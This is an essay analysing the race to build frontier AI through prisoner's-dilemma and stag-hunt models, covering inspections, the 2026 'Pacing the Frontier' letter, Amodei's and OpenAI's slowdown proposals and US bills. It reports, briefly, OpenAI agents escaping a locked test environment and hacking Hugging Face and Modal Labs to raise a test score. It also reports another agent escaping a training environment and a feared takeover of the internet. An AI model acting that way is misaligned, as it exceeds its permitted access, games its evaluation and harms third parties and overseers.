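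If being the only builder is worth 50 instead of 10, racing alone brings +20 instead of −20. A and B then each do best by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with −30 when they could have had 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone doesn't solve it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That is also true in a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a company or country would still want to race if it knew that everybody else had stopped. It would in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt.

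Many people inside the companies say they would rather slow down together, which suggests a stag hunt. President Trump sounds more like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who would see a Chinese pause as an opportunity. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him saying that the United States is ahead of China, that "I want to keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Even in a stag hunt, holding back makes sense for A only if it is confident that B will too. If *p* is the chance that B races, A's expected payoff is −30*p* − 20(1 − *p*) from racing and −100*p* from holding back. Racing is better once *p* is above 2/9, or about 22%, so A has to be at least 78% sure that B will hold back. The required confidence in each rival rises with the number of rivals. If five companies are in the same position and any one of them could do the damage, each has to be about 94% sure that each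 of the other four will hold back, since 0.94⁴ is about 0.78.

### What inspections would change

In a stag hunt, inspectors only need to reassure each side that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to make cheating unprofitable. A fine or sanctions could do that, but so could the other side's reaction. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for its rival to start racing too. The cheat gets −30 if they catch it and +20 if they don't, so on average it gets

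20(1 − *d*) − 30*d* = 20 − 50*d*,

which is less than zero if *d* is above 0.4. An agreement can therefore hold without a world government to punish anyone, as long as each side knows that the race would resume. The honest side would want much better odds than 40%, though, because a cheat that escapes detection costs it 100.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating quickly. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR found, a country that cheated for a year before anyone noticed would lengthen its models' time horizons about tenfold while its rival made no progress, so annual inspections would be of little use.

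Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to put outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently, with the same kind of access as employees. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would help companies in one country trust one another. Rival governments are much less likely to let each other's inspectors into their laboratories, so proposals for a treaty rely more on tracking chips.

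### The letter and Amodei's change of position

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which about 1,200 people have signed. It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

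The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that this was deliberate, so that people who thought a slowdown premature could still sign. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to a count Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed in a similar way about its safety.

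Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Eighteen months earlier, he had sounded much more like a determinist. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he called AI progress inexorable and wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", by changing the order in which people build things and how they introduce them to society.

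He gives two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do enormous damage, perhaps by taking over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

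So the change was partly in how valuable Amodei thought the time would be. Even the 2025 essay was less determinist than its line about the bus. In it, Amodei supported limits on chip exports partly because democracies could build a lead and then use some of it to make their models safer, which assumes that whoever is ahead can choose to slow down.

By the autonomy test, Amodei now treats when AI arrives as open, but has hardly changed his position on whether it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling a pause infeasible is a prediction about what people will agree to, while calling it undesirable is a reason not to agree. Because he heads a leading AI company, his opposition also helps to make a pause infeasible. He does write that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build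 AI safely.

Amodei rejects determinism about AI's effects. He writes that the risk of disaster depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll, as some people imagine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because otherwise Anthropic could not justify building AI in the hope that rivals will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks those practices are still woefully inadequate. They disagree about whether careful work is enough to make superintelligence safe, and neither can settle that by pointing out that people have choices.

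### Limits that somebody has to measure

In the November essay, Amodei proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

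On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In 2021 Altman had called the coming future "unstoppable", but OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that people must deliberately choose what kind of world to build. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

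Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. Those details would remove the incentive to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma. Without them, the proposal could work only if the companies already trusted one another.

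OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It equals e^L, where L is the average loss in the scaling laws. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A model can get better at tasks this way without getting better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build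 a far more capable model. Kaplan's objection is a serious problem for this limit, but it doesn't show that every other measure would fail.

Companies may also need permission to cooperate. Antitrust law stops competitors from making many kinds of agreement to limit their output, and Amodei writes that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The pressure to race therefore comes partly from laws that forbid some of the agreements that could relieve it, and governments could change those laws without China's help.

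Congress is considering several proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

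Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and ban superintelligence altogether.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the growth rate METR reports, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

### Whether anything has slowed

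Calls for a slowdown are common, but no published measurement shows that AI progress has slowed. METR's figures from October and November still showed rapid progress. Amodei himself promises only that progress "will still seem fast".

Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. Constantin reports that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it is alarmed enough. But OpenAI has not shown how far they set it back, and it makes this claim while arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals.

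Governments have delayed the release of AI models. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. These cases are good evidence that a government can act quickly against a product. But a company can keep training its next model while officials hold up the current one, so a delayed release does not necessarily slow progress in AI capabilities.

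Anthropic's 14-day rule is aimed at the trajectory itself, but the wait is short. If each new generation of models took four months (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 11%, while a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it by roughly 50–75%. These increases would be smaller if developers got useful work done while they waited.

### The case against pacing

Trump's main argument is that China would catch up. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, which brings the worst result in both games. A country can safely give up only as much time as it is ahead, so one with a six-month lead would fall behind if it took an extra year. Axios adds that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap.

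The Chinese government has not welcomed the American calls either. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and China described the calls as something from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei asks the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports, and says that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. They may see this as an offer to slow down together while China stays behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

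The two governments have shown some openness to cooperating, however. In May, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had discussed possibly working together on guardrails for AI, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a pro-Trump institute. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. None of this is an agreement to slow down, but if leaders in both countries came to believe that warning, winning the race would be worth less to them, and the prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt.

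According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets regulators to serve its own interests. Critics with very different politics share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), finds sincere worry "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest".

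The suspicion is reasonable, because rules can protect the companies that already lead. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), a Chinese article about the employees' letter, observes that regulation would make advanced AI more expensive to develop and so strengthen the largest firms. It adds that the signatories have also seen capabilities grow much faster than people can check and repair the results.

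A more useful question is whom each rule would restrict. An expensive audit for every developer would hurt small companies most, while a waiting period for only the most capable models would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI first. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. But a lead is valuable, and a rule that makes everyone wait also gives rivals less chance to overtake the leading companies.

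Slowing AI down would do harm even if everyone behaved well. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slowdown would put more families through the same experience. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a credible agreement to slow down might also cause a crash. Avoiding a substantial risk of catastrophe would justify these harms, but they are a good reason to insist that developers use the time well.

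### Predictions that make themselves true

People who call AI inevitable could be helping to make it so. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false belief can lead people to act in a way that makes it true. If depositors wrongly think a bank is about to fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

A prediction can have this effect only if the outcome depends on people who believe it. For example, depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. With AI, the effect depends on which game the rivals are playing. In the stag hunt, A races once it thinks there is more than a 22% chance that B will. If experts persuade both sides that a race is inevitable, both will race, although each would have held back if it had trusted the other to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would have raced anyway,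 but talk of inevitability could still do harm by persuading governments that inspections are not worth the trouble.

Merton also described how to break the circle. In the 1930s the United States began to insure bank deposits, which gave depositors much less reason to panic. Reliable inspections could similarly give rival states less to fear from trusting each other.

*Talking AI into Being* (2022), by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, found that four governments present AI as inevitable in their national strategies, while also promising leadership and describing a distinct path for each country. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that these governments are already helping to create the future they describe by investing heavily in it. This is plausible, but a study of documents cannot show that the language caused the spending. Officials who feared their rivals might have spent just as much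 without calling AI inevitable.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages governments to cut corners on safety, makes it harder to discuss the risks openly, and may start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was then racing to build AGI or superintelligence, although American companies and politicians often said it was. If he was right, they were reacting to a partly imaginary rival, and their reaction gave China a reason to start racing.

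There is very little evidence on whether calling AI inevitable makes the public less willing to regulate it. The closest experiment is a 2018 survey in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave some Americans a short text about the dangers of an AI arms race with China. Those readers supported cooperating with China more strongly than investing in military AI, while people who read a nationalist text, or no extra text, supported the two about equally. This suggests that the way people describe a race can slightly affect opinion, at least for a few minutes, but it doesn't show what happens when people hear for years that nobody can stop AI.

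A prediction can also lead people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. Many of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* expect AI to automate AI research soon, and so want a way to slow it down. John Schulman, a signatory, wrote that the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge is very valuable in a stag hunt, because each side needs to know that the others would also prefer to hold back.

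In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička distinguishes the technological singularity, a threshold in what AI can do, from a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect that threshold. The conflict he expects over AI could therefore begin well before anyone builds superintelligence. It could speed AI up, slow it down or prevent the technological singularity. It could also change little if people ignore the warnings.

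The theory allows for so many outcomes that it is hard to test. An arms race that began because both sides expected superintelligence would seem to fit it as well as a ban would. Jedlička does usefully require the response to be powerful enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI. By December 2026, expectations of self-improving AI had led to a petition, several bills and some short pauses. Governance may be starting to change, but there is no sign yet that capabilities are growing more slowly.
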